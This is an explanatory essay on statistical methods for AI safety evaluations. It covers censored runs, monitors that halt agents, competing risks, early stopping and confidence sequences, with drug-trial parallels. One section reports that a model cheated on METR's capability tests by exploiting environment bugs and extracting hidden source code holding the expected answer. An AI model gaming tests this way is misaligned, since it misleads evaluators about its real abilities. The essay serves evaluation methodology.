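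Many published survival curves don't state how many patients were censored, but Fojo and Labadie show how to estimate it. In their example, 173 patients enroll, the curve stands at 93.75% after six months, and 138 patients remain at risk. With no censoring before the six-month scan, about 162 patients would have been free of progression, which is 24 more than remain at risk, so the estimate is 24 censored patients. If all the censoring came before the scan, the estimate is 26. The actual number was 25. If the analysis began more than six months after the last patient enrolled, nobody should have been censored in the first six months merely for joining late, so any censoring in that period needs an explanation.

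### Different risks, identical data

Without further assumptions, no statistical test on the ten runs can show whether the censoring was informative. A random timer might have stopped the four interrupted runs, or an operator with perfect foresight might have stopped each of them one minute before it would have failed. Every number in the table of ten runs would be the same in both cases, but in the second case the true share of failures would be 60%.

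Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved this in general. He considered animals exposed to several causes of death, where an observer sees only when each animal died and from which cause. For any pattern the observer finds, some model in which the causes act independently reproduces it exactly. An independent model's good fit to the data is therefore no evidence of independence, even with unlimited data.

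In his worked example, the probability of escaping the first cause until time t₁ and the second until time t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

The last term links the two causes, so the longer an animal escapes the second, the more vulnerable it is to the first. If the first cause were the only one, 63% of animals would die of it by time 10. Assuming the causes are independent gives exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²) for survival, which puts deaths from the first cause by time 10 at 86%, even if the calculation contains no mistakes. The same mathematics applies if the first cause is an agent's failure and the second is an interruption.

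*The identifiability of the competing risks model (1989)* gives conditions under which an analyst can avoid this result by using data on each subject's characteristics. But those conditions include a particular form for the hazard, such as the proportional hazards of the Cox model, so the analyst is replacing one assumption with another. For most teams, the best evidence about the censoring will be a record of who or what stopped each run, and why.

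### Bounds and tipping points

The most cautious remedy is to assume nothing about the interrupted runs. Anywhere from two to six of these ten runs could then have failed, so the failure share lies between 20% and 60%, before allowing for chance.

*Survival Analysis Part IV* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes this best-case and worst-case analysis and notes the drawback that it works best when few patients are missing, which is when the bias is small anyway. Some fields adopt the worst case. A review of nicotine replacement trials, for instance, counted everyone who dropped out as still smoking. That convention suits safety work when few runs are interrupted. With four in ten interrupted, it would triple the safeguard's estimated failure rate, even if power cuts had caused every interruption.

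Knowing why runs were stopped can narrow the bounds. Suppose that, according to the log, power cuts ended the runs at hours 3 and 18, and a worried operator stopped the two at hour 10. The analyst can treat the power cuts as independent censoring and apply the best and worst cases only to the two runs the operator stopped. The estimate then lies between 24% and 49%.

A *tipping-point analysis* asks how different the interrupted runs would have to be before the conclusion changed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate in effect gives the run that stopped at hour 3 a 28.9% chance of failing by hour 40, and gives each of the other three a 20% chance. If interrupted runs would have had θ times the hazard of those that continued, the estimate becomes

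[2 + (1 − 0.711^θ) + 3 × (1 − 0.8^θ)] / 10.

| Hazard of interrupted runs, compared with runs that continued | Estimated 40-hour failure probability |
|---|---|
| Zero | 20% |
| Half | 25% |
| The same (Kaplan–Meier) | 29% |
| Twice | 36% |
| Five times | 48% |
| Ten times | 56% |
| Certain to fail | 60% |

If the team had decided beforehand to reject the safeguard when the estimate exceeded 40%, the tipping point would be θ = 2.8. A ratio that high is very hard to believe if power cuts ended the runs. It is easy to believe if an experienced operator stopped them because they looked wrong, and in that case the team should not rely on the 29% estimate. The analysis does not show which ratio is true, but people who know how the runs ended can argue more productively about "nearly three times as dangerous" than about whether censoring is independent. If the team had instead required the upper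 confidence limit to be below 40%, the safeguard would already have failed, whatever the value of θ.

### Eight patients in a melanoma trial

The SWOG S1801 trial compared two schedules for pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, in 313 patients with melanoma that surgeons could remove. Of these, 154 received the drug before and after surgery, and 159 received it only after. At two years, an estimated 72% of the first group were alive without a recurrence or another event that the trial counted, compared with 49% of the second (p = 0.004 for the difference between the event-free survival curves).

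Olivier and Prasad (2024), in *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma*, reconstructed approximate patient records from the published curves. They estimated that 27 patients (17.5%) in the early-treatment group were censored in the first six months, compared with 19 (11.9%) in the other group. In cancer trials, the gap is usually about two percentage points, with more censoring in the comparison group. They suspect that side effects of the early treatment caused frail patients to drop out, who were also more likely to relapse.

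Their sensitivity analysis is a simple tipping-point analysis. They picked eight censored patients at random from the early-treatment group, to match the excess of 27 over 19, and counted each as having an event when censored. The difference between the two groups was then no longer statistically significant.

This shows that the trial's p-value was fragile, but it is weaker evidence against the treatment. The analysis assumes the worst about eight patients in one group and nothing unusual about anyone in the other. The imbalance in censoring could itself be luck, since a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in six. And turning eight early withdrawals into events would lower the 72% to only about 68%, which is still far above 49%. (Half the patients had less than about 15 months of follow-up, so the two-year figures are less solid than they look.)

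Olivier and Prasad also object to a rule in the trial's protocol that assigned an event time of 84 days to any patient who, for whatever reason, did not go on to the treatment after surgery. In the early-treatment group, the stage before that treatment could last up to 23 weeks, so the rule could make an event seem earlier or later than it was. Moving many events to one day can also change their order relative to the withdrawals, which can change the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The published data don't include the true times, so nobody outside the trial can work out which group the rule favored.

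### Weighting the runs that remain

If the team knows what made interruption more likely, it can correct for the resulting bias with *inverse probability of censoring weighting*. The team estimates each run's probability of running uninterrupted up to a given time, then weights each run still under observation by one divided by that probability. A run that had a 25% chance of remaining counts as four, representing itself and three similar runs that were stopped.

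The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the version of this weighting that uses no information about the runs. It counts each failure as 1 divided by the chance of remaining uninterrupted until then. That chance was 9/10 until hour 6 and 9/10 × 6/8 × 5/6, or 56%, until hour 25, so the two failures count as 1.11 and 1.78 runs.

Now suppose the logs show that the agent ignored an instruction during the first hour in five of the runs: the one that stopped at hour 3, the two that stopped at hour 10, and the two that failed. Among these five, the chance of remaining uninterrupted was 4/5 up to hour 6 and 4/5 × 1/3, or 27%, up to hour 25. The two failures now have weights of 1.25 and 3.75, which sum to 5. No run without this warning sign failed, so the estimate is 5/10, or 50%.

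This estimate might be much better than 28.9%, or the difference might be due to chance, since there were only ten runs. The failure at hour 25 now counts as almost four runs. If that run had reached the limit safely, the estimate would have been 12.5%. If one of the four runs that did reach the limit had also ignored an instruction, the estimate would have been 36%. If the operator had stopped the run that failed at hour 25 at hour 10, along with the other two, there would have been no runs with the warning sign left to reweight after that hour.

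*Positivity* is the requirement that every kind of subject has some chance of remaining uncensored. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* distinguishes violations that happen by chance in small samples from structural ones, which persist however large the sample is. If the rule is to stop every run that triggers a red alert, weighting can't be used to estimate how those runs would have ended. Analysts often cap extreme weights. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, which simulates the similar weights used to compare treatments, found that capping makes survival curves less variable but more biased.

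Weighting also cannot remove bias from unmeasured factors. Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* and recommend sensitivity analyses alongside weighting. For example, if the operator acted on an unlogged hunch, the weights won't correct for it.

People who test AI agents have options that doctors lack. In a sealed test environment, the operator can mark a run as suspicious and let it continue, which avoids the censoring. If the team saved the agent's state when it stopped the run, it can also restart from there several times, much as Anthropic replayed the transcript from AISI's test. Those replays give a direct estimate of what would otherwise be inferred by weighting other runs. With only four interrupted runs, replaying them seems a far better use of time than building a weighting model.

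### When a monitor halts a run

So far the interruptions have been accidents of the evaluation. Suppose instead that a monitor, a program that watches the agent for signs of trouble, had permanently halted the four runs. The team could legitimately count a halt as a success, as a failure that the monitor prevented, or as missing data, depending on which question it wants to answer.

| Question about a 40-hour run | How to treat a halt | Estimate from the ten runs |
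|---|---|---|
| How often will the agent fail with this monitor running? | A competing event, after which failure is impossible | 20% |
| How often will a run end in a failure or a halt? | An event, like a failure | 60% |
| How often would the agent fail if nothing halted it? | Missing data | 28.9% if halts are unrelated to risk, otherwise 20% to 60% |

The numbers that served as best- and worst-case bounds are now direct estimates of two other quantities. Drug-trial statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*. *Are Quality of Randomized Clinical Trials and ESMO-Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale*, a review of cancer trials, argues that most major trials should aim for the effect expected in practice, which means recording each patient's outcome regardless of interruptions. The first row is the equivalent for an agent that will always run with the monitor.

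The third row matters to anyone who wants to know how heavily safety depends on the monitor. Independent censoring is least plausible there, because the monitor is meant to halt the runs most likely to fail. A perfect monitor would halt every dangerous run just before it failed, so there would be no failures. A Kaplan–Meier analysis that treated halts as censoring would then estimate the failure probability at 0%, far below the agent's failure rate *without* the monitor.

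For the first row, the Kaplan–Meier estimate errs in the other direction, because it passes the weight of halted runs to runs that can still fail. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that people have interpreted such estimates as the probability of the event in an ideal world without the competing events. The proper tool for the real world is the *cumulative incidence function*. At each failure time, the analyst multiplies the share of runs that have neither failed nor been halted by the share of those that fail at that moment, and then adds up the results:

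cumulative incidence = sum of (share still running just before) × d/n.

Just before hour 6, 90% of the runs are still going and one in nine fails, which adds 10%. Just before hour 25, 50% are still going and one in five fails, which adds another 10%. The total is 20%, compared with 28.9% from Kaplan–Meier. Here the total equals 2/10 because every run either had an event or reached the limit. If a power cut had also ended some runs, the formula would still work if we treated those runs as ordinary censoring.

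The first section's example, where failures and interruptions each occur at a constant 0.02 per hour, shows the error more clearly. 40% of all runs ended in failure, and 55% would have if nothing had interrupted them. If the interruptions are halts that will also happen in deployment, 40% is the right answer. Kaplan–Meier would give 55% for failures and, by the same method, 55% for halts. These add up to 110%, which is impossible because no run can end in both.

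Barenbrug and colleagues found a smaller gap in an invented data set of psoriasis patients. When they censored patients who stopped a drug because it didn't work, the estimated probability of stopping because of side effects within ten years was 27%, compared with a cumulative incidence of 19%. They cite a rule of thumb that competing events need their own analysis once they affect more than 10% of subjects or are at least as common as the event of interest. The four halts among the ten runs meet both conditions.

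The agent's cumulative incidence of failure is 20%, but half of the other 80% of runs were halted before the agent did any harm or finished its work. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns that one minus the cumulative incidence includes subjects who had the competing event first, so the 80% is not the share of runs that went well. A monitor that halted every run in its first minute would have a cumulative incidence of failure close to zero, so a team should always report the share of halts next to the share of failures.

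### What to do with runs that cheated

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, met the same problem when it tried to measure a capability, the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

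GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
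|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Cheating works like a competing event here, because once the model has cheated, nobody can observe whether it would have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules, given its tendency to cheat, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Discarding the attempts where it cheated comes closest to measuring what it could do if it were unable to cheat, but only if it cheats as often on attempts it would have solved honestly as on those it would have failed. That is doubtful, since a model has more reason to cheat when it is stuck.

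If three of ten attempts at a task succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four cheat, the success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 50% when the cheating attempts are discarded and 70% when cheating counts as success. The time horizon magnifies such differences, because it comes from a curve fitted to success rates across tasks of different lengths. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, and so with little evidence of where the curve falls to 50%. This is a failure of positivity, and it widened the interval for the time horizon, whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

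The interval for the standard method, 5 to 40 hours, leaves out the uncertainty about how to score cheating. It also assumes that METR detected all the cheating, because any attempt with undetected cheating counts as a success. If the question is whether the model is capable enough to be dangerous, scoring cheats as failures could understate the danger, because some of those attempts may conceal a real ability to do the task. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

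### Setting the budget before sampling

An evaluator who controls when observation ends can make the censoring independent by design. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) do this in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, for a model that answers the same prompt repeatedly. Their failure time T is the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. For a model that is rarely unsafe, T might be in the millions, so any practical test will censor most prompts.

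The team must fix the sampling budget for each prompt before it sees any of the responses to be tested. The budget may depend on the prompt, for example on whether it looks harmless or dangerous, but not on those responses. Extending the budget because the first few responses seemed borderline would break the assumption, just as the suspicious operator does.

The method produces a lower bound L for each prompt, with the claim that the first unsafe response will not come before response L. It has four steps:

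1. Use one set of prompts to train a model that predicts how T varies with the prompt. For any chosen risk level, the model gives a candidate bound for each prompt.
2. Take a second set of prompts, the calibration set. For each one, choose a target number of responses with a cap M, and let a weighted coin decide whether to sample up to that target or skip the prompt.
3. Estimate how often a candidate bound is too high. Among the prompts sampled far enough to check it, count those with an unsafe response before the bound, and weight each by one over its probability of being sampled. Divide the total by the number of calibration prompts.
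4. Choose the highest risk level for which the estimated error, at that level and every lower one, is within the permitted rate, such as 10%.

The third step uses inverse-probability weighting again, but without its main weakness, which is having to guess what made censoring likely. Davidov and colleagues set the coin's probabilities themselves, so they know the weights exactly. To keep the weights small, they choose the probabilities that minimize the average weight within the total budget. Unless a probability reaches its limit of 1, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the target, so a prompt with a target four times as long has half the chance of being sampled.

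The guarantee allows for bad luck in the calibration data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n],

where α is the permitted error rate, γ is the largest possible weight and n is the number of calibration prompts. It requires no particular hazard shape and no accuracy from the trained model, and the responses to a prompt may depend on one another. The prompts themselves, however, must be independent draws from the same source as those in later use.

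Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, using 99,442 prompts (sentence openings) from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection. The model generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier decided which were toxic. They used about 19,900 prompts for calibration, with γ = 2 and a target of 90%. With δ = 5%, the formula gives a guaranteed share of about 85.6%. The observed share stayed close to 90% at every budget, and the bounds became more informative as the budget rose. The trained model's raw predictions were too cautious. A simpler scheme that ignored the prompt when setting budgets gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

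With ten calibration prompts and γ = 2, the formula guarantees nothing, because the amount to subtract is 197 percentage points. Reducing that amount to ten points takes about 3,900 prompts. Independent censoring removes the bias, but an evaluation still needs enough trials.

The bound also can't exceed the cap M, which in this experiment was twice the average budget per prompt. A team with an average budget of 100 responses per prompt therefore can't claim more than 200 safe ones for any prompt, however safe the model is. The 90% guarantee holds across all prompts together. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds hold. A developer would be making this assumption if it used the bounds to decide which prompts could skip further safety checks.

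## Stopping an evaluation early

When an operator interrupts one run at hour 10, that run is censored and the evaluation continues. Survival analysis can account for the interrupted run. It can't account for a team's decision to end the whole evaluation because it looked at the results after ten runs and thought it had seen enough, since the data contain no record of that decision.

To keep the two problems apart, assume from here on that nobody interrupts a run, so each one either fails or reaches 40 hours.

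### Ten planned runs or a first failure

Suppose two teams each observe nine successful runs followed by a failure. If one team had planned exactly ten runs and the other had planned to continue until the first failure, they would get different one-sided 95% upper bounds on the failure probability from the same data.

The bound is the value of p at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time, and "this good or better" depends on what else could have happened. For the team that planned ten runs, it means no failures or one failure:

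(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.05, so p = 39.4%.

For the team that was waiting for a failure, it means lasting at least ten runs, so the first nine must all succeed:

(1 − p)^9 = 0.05, so p = 28.3%.

A safeguard that fails 30% of the time would fail at most once in 15% of evaluations planned for ten runs, but would reach a tenth run in only 4% of evaluations planned to stop at the first failure. The plan also affects the upper bound on the failure rate of the agent, which failed twice in ten runs. The bound is 50.7% if the team planned ten runs, and 42.9% if it planned to stop at the second failure and that failure came in the tenth run. Neither plan is dishonest, but readers need to know which one the team followed to tell which bound is right.

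The stopping rule also affects the estimate itself. A team that stops at its first failure, after N runs, would naturally report a failure rate of 1/N. The average of 1/N over many such evaluations is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

which is 25.6% when the true rate is 10%. One evaluation in ten fails on its first run and reports 100%, and those evaluations alone contribute ten points to the average. The only unbiased estimate under this rule is absurd: 100% if the first run fails and 0% otherwise. Pooling works much better. A hundred such evaluations would contain 100 failures in about 1,000 runs, which is the correct 10%.

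On average, stopping an evaluation at a failure makes a safeguard look worse than it is, while stopping because there have been few failures makes it look better. For example, if a safeguard really fails 30% of the time, a team that plans twenty runs but stops after ten if it has seen two failures or fewer will, on average, underestimate the failure rate.

| | Share of evaluations | Average reported failure rate |
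|---|---|---|
| Stops after 10 runs | 38% | 15.4% |
| Continues to 20 runs | 62% | 34.5% |
| All evaluations, counted equally | 100% | 27.2% |
| All failures divided by all runs | 100% | 30.0% |

The evaluations that stop early report about half the true failure rate. No one has miscounted anything. They stopped because they had been lucky.

### Testing again until it passes

A team can also stop at a favorable point by repeating a whole test until the safeguard passes. Suppose a company will release a safeguard only after ten runs without a failure. A safeguard that fails in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of passing. If it doesn't pass, the developers adjust it and repeat the test. If their adjustments don't change the failure rate, the chance of passing at least one of three tests is 1 − 0.65^3, or 72%.

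The final report would then describe ten clean runs and an upper bound of 25.9%. If the reader knows only that the best of three ten-run tests was clean, the correct bound is 33.5%, the failure rate at which at least one of the three tests would be clean 5% of the time.

Developers can fairly treat an adjusted safeguard as new, and discount its old failures, if the adjustment worked. A clean test is weak evidence that it did, because a useless adjustment is followed by a clean test 35% of the time. The team should therefore report every test, including the failed ones, and what it changed between them. This may even help its case. If the first two tests had one failure each and the changes made no difference, the full record is two failures in 30 runs. Treated as 30 planned runs, that gives an upper bound of 19.5% on the failure rate, which is lower than the bound from the clean test alone.

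### Drug trials that stopped for good news

Medicine has the best evidence on how much stopping early matters in practice. Drug trials often include *interim analyses*, in which a committee looks at the results so far and may end the trial if the drug seems to be working. Researchers call trials that end this way *truncated*.

*Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 143 such trials. The median trial had only 66 events (deaths, heart attacks or other outcomes the drug was meant to prevent). The median risk ratio was 0.53, meaning that the drug appeared to cut the risk by 47%, a reduction few drugs achieve. Of the 143 reports, 48 lacked information on whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop, and 129 had no analysis that adjusted for the early stop.

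Stopping rules almost guarantee such large effects. A common rule for a trial with one interim analysis, at the halfway point, allows stopping only if the result is at least about 2.8 standard deviations from no effect. With 66 events and two equal groups, that requires a split of at least 45 to 21, so the drug must appear to at least halve the risk, whatever its true effect.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that were not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the truncated trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the truncated ones would show about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the other trials showed no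 statistically significant benefit. The gap was largest when the truncated trial had fewer than 500 events. Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap after adjustment for the number of events.

In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials and set the true effect of each drug themselves, because the true effect of a real drug is unknown. They modeled the trials on a real one with 508 patients. A panel of physicians and pharmacists supplied the assumptions about how well new drugs work: half do nothing, 39% reduce risk by about 15%, a few do much better and 5% cause harm. In the 4.7% of simulated trials that crossed the stopping boundary, the median overestimate of the relative risk reduction was 14.9 percentage points. The median observed reduction was 55%, and the median true reduction was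 39%. Less than 1% of these trials had stopped for a harmful drug, so early stopping exaggerated a benefit far more often than it made a harmful drug look beneficial.

A trial needed about 250 events to keep the typical overestimate below five points. This threshold comes from trials of drugs for common heart and circulation problems, and Liu and Garrison advise researchers in other fields to run their own simulations. They also found that the median overestimate rose to 23.9 points when the panel's assumptions about the drugs were more pessimistic. A safeguard that seemed unlikely to work but does well in a short test therefore deserves more suspicion than one with a good track record. No one has worked out an equivalent threshold for AI safeguards, but an evaluation with two failures is probably far below it.

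### Whether the bias cancels out

Many statisticians thought that Bassler and colleagues had made a mistake. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of letters to the medical journal *JAMA*, Berry, Carlin and Connor compared the analysis to moving patients who did well into a trial's treatment group after the fact. Trials are stopped early for benefit because their results are good, so their results are naturally better than those of other trials. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, and that the term makes no sense for a subset of results selected by their outcomes.

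It would be fairer to compare truncated trials with fixed-size trials that also came out positive, since readers tend to hear about those too. Freidlin and Korn (2009), in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, set out to measure the exaggeration in stopped trials relative to that group. In Liu and Garrison's simulations, which allow a similar comparison, trials that ran to their planned end and found a significant benefit also overestimated it, by a median of 5.3 points. These trials had a median of 194 events, against 72 in the truncated trials, and Liu and Garrison conclude that the number of events matters most, whether or not a trial stops early. Much of the overestimation in truncated trials comes from their small size and from readers noticing them only when they succeed.

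The exaggeration can also disappear when all the evaluations are combined. In the example with a true failure rate of 30%, the evaluations that stopped early gave 15.4% and the others gave 34.5%, but dividing all failures by all runs gave exactly 30%. *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure* (Law, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) explains this using trials of a drug that has no effect. Each trial stops halfway if the drug looks beneficial, and continues otherwise. Trials that stop overestimate the effect by B on average. Trials that continue have an average error of −B at the halfway point, which the second half of the data reduces to −B/2. The longer trials contain twice as much information, so they get twice the weight, and the weighted average error is (B − 2 × B/2)/3 = 0.

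Leaving out the truncated trials would therefore create a bias. In the 30% example, only the evaluations reporting 34.5% would remain. Schou and Marschner investigated this for pooled analyses of drug trials in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*. Law and colleagues report that they found no bias from including truncated trials, but a substantial bias from excluding them. *Treatment effect estimates for nontruncated trials need adjustment when conducting sensitivity analyses*, by Schou, Marschner and Askie, points out that official guidelines recommend checking the results without truncated trials but don't account for the trials that could have stopped early and didn't.

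Pooled analyses usually weight each study by its estimated precision, but a study of a yes-or-no outcome with few failures appears more precise than it is. Law and colleagues found that this biased the weighted average even for trials of fixed size, making low rates look too low. In the extreme case, a study with no failures has an estimated standard error of zero, so its weight would be infinite. Weighting each study by its number of runs avoids the problem.

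The cancellation also works only if the other trials exist and people can find them. In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori argue that real truncated trials carry more weight than theory predicts, perhaps because an apparent success discourages further trials that would correct it. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) cites an earlier finding that truncated trials made up more than 40% of the weight in over a third of the pooled analyses that included them. When Bassler and colleagues compared truncated trials with all trials, including the truncated ones, the ratio of relative risks was still 0.85, so the exaggeration shrank but did not disappear.

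For AI safeguards, the critics are probably right in theory, but Bassler and colleagues are closer to the practical situation. A developer usually has one evaluation of one version of a safeguard, and nobody will run the twenty others needed to average out chance error. Law and colleagues likewise suggest that the bias in trials that stop early may matter more when a trial is analyzed on its own. A regulator that collected every evaluation, including the disappointing ones, could pool them and worry much less about this bias.

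### The argument that stopping rules are irrelevant

Many Bayesians reject the premise of this discussion. They argue that two teams with the same ten results have learned the same thing about the safeguard, whatever each team privately planned about when to stop. The American statistician Leonard Savage recalled that he found this idea scandalous when the British statistician George Barnard put it to him in 1952, but by 1962 he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it.

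The argument has three premises:

1. Data should change beliefs about p only through the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data at each possible value of p.
2. A stopping rule that depends only on the recorded results multiplies the likelihood by a number that does not involve p. For nine successes and then a failure, the likelihood is 10p(1 − p)^9 for the count from ten planned runs and p(1 − p)^9 for a team waiting for a failure. The 10 cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.
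3. The prior describes beliefs about the safeguard, which do not depend on the team's plans for testing it.

Both teams should therefore reach the same conclusion. With a uniform prior, both get an upper 95% credible bound of 36.4%, instead of 39.4% for one and 28.3% for the other.

The premise about priors fails for some popular ones, such as the Jeffreys prior, whose formula depends on the design of the study. This prior gives an upper bound of 33.1% for ten planned runs and 27.0% for stopping at the first failure. A Bayesian who wants stopping rules to be irrelevant has to give it up, or at least use one version of it for both designs.

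The premise about stopping rules also has limits. If an operator ended the evaluation because the agent had started to look erratic, and the records don't mention it, the decision to stop carries information about p. Similarly, if the team hides its failed tests, the probability of seeing a clean report is the probability that at least one test was clean, and a Bayesian has to use that as the likelihood.

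Critics who care about error rates dispute the first premise. Suppose a team wants to claim its safeguard fails less than 10% of the time. It computes the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 29 runs and, if the bound isn't below 10%, checks again after 46, 61 and 76 runs. The table gives the chance that a safeguard with a true failure rate of 10% will have passed by each check.

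| Runs so far | Failures allowed | Chance of a wrong claim by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 10.3% |

Each bound would be valid on its own, but together they double the intended 5% error rate. A team that kept testing indefinitely would eventually pass a safeguard like this one with probability 1.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior would see no problem here, because at each of these points the probability that the failure rate is below 10% is between 95% and 96%. If failure rates among real safeguards were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 95% of the team's claims would be true, whatever its stopping rule. That guarantee applies to the mix of safeguards that teams test, whereas the error rate applies to a single safeguard that isn't good enough. The guarantee also depends on the prior being accurate, so a regulator has good reason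 to ask for the error rate if it suspects that many developers will submit mediocre safeguards and keep testing until they pass.

### Planning the looks in advance

The simplest remedy is to set the number of runs in advance and stick to it. If that is too rigid, a *group-sequential design* lets the team look at the results at a few planned points, with stricter requirements for making a claim so that the total chance of a wrong one stays at 5%.

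For the 10% claim, the option to stop early adds only two runs to the maximum. With a single analysis, the team could make the claim after 46 runs with at most one failure. To allow an earlier finish, it can plan to stop after 36 runs if there are no failures, and otherwise continue to 48 and allow one failure in total. A safeguard that fails 10% of the time passes at 36 runs with probability 0.9^36, or 2.3%. It passes at 48 runs if it fails exactly once in the first 36 and never afterwards, which has probability 36 × 0.1 × 0.9^47, or 2.5%. Its total chance of passing is therefore 4.8%.

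Checking the results once before the end adds at most two runs and saves up to ten. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 92% of the time under either plan, but the plan with the early check uses only about 40 runs on average. The team can also stop at any point if there are too many failures, because stopping for that reason never produces a false claim of safety.

Drug trials work on the same principle, though they mostly compare two groups. *Stopping or Reporting Early for Positive Results in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, 2009) explains that when extremely positive results cross such a boundary, a trial's monitoring committee may recommend releasing them early. With two equally spaced looks at the data, the *Pocock* boundary requires about 2.18 standard deviations at both. The *O'Brien–Fleming* boundary requires about 2.8 at the first look but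 only about 1.98 at the last, close to the usual 1.96. It is popular because a trial that runs its full course loses almost no statistical power.

To use these boundaries, the team must know in advance when it will look at the data. *Alpha spending*, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this requirement. The team chooses in advance a function that sets how much of the 5% it may use by the time a fraction t of the planned information has arrived. With 5% × t², for example, it may use 1.25% by the halfway point. If a look comes late or the team adds one, it calculates the boundary from what the function allows by then, minus what earlier looks used. The timing of the looks still must not depend on how good the results are.

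A stricter stopping boundary makes a wrong claim less likely, but it doesn't correct the estimate, because a trial needs more luck to cross it. In Liu and Garrison's simulations, raising the boundary from 2 to 3 standard deviations only reduced the median overestimate from 15.7 to 14.5 points. *Stopping rules and estimation problems in clinical trials* (Hughes and Pocock, 1988) found that the typical bias under group-sequential plans was small overall but greater in trials that stopped early. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming note that methods for shrinking these estimates exist but people use them less often than they should.

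They also defend early stopping. If a drug clearly saves lives, it is hard to justify giving half the patients something else just to measure the benefit more precisely. This argument is strong in medicine but much weaker for an agent in a sealed test environment, where another ten runs mostly take time and money. An AI developer who stops early because the results are good usually can't justify it by the interests of the test subjects.

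### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

Some teams can't plan when they will look at their results, because the results arrive continuously on a dashboard and people will check it. These teams can use a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after every run. With 95% probability, *all* of the intervals contain the true value, so a team can stop at any time, for any reason, and its latest interval is still valid.

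One way to build a confidence sequence is by betting. For each possible failure rate v, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against v being the true rate, at odds that would be fair if it were. If v is the true rate, the gambler can't expect to profit under any stopping rule. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who quit at $20 would make money on average. The gambler's wealth is an *e-process*. The confidence sequence drops every v against which the gambler has reached $20.

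If the gambler spreads the bets evenly over all alternative failure rates, the wealth after k failures in n runs is

wealth against v = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k) × v^k × (1 − v)^(n − k)].

After n runs, the denominator is n + 1 times the binomial probability of the observed count. The interval therefore contains every v at which that probability is more than 0.05/(n + 1).

| Result | Exact interval, number of runs fixed in advance | Confidence sequence |
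|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 41.7% |
| 2 failures in 10 | 2.5% to 55.6% | 1.0% to 64.7% |
| 0 failures in 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 7.3% |
| 10 failures in 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 2.9% to 22.8% |

For the agent's two failures in ten runs, the interval becomes about a fifth wider. For 100 runs without a failure, the upper limit doubles. Bets that concentrate on low failure rates would give a tighter interval when there are no failures, but a wider one if the safeguard failed often.

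The gambler's wealth partly reconciles the two camps because it is also a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A Bayesian who rejects a particular failure rate only when the Bayes factor against it reaches 20 will wrongly reject the true rate at most 5% of the time, under any stopping rule. A 95% credible interval can exclude the true rate more often than that under some stopping rules.

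### Stopping a language-model evaluation

Early stopping suits tests of language models because scoring answers can be expensive and the evaluator can stop at any point. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method in which the evaluator scores answers to questions from a large fixed pool until the interval is narrow enough.

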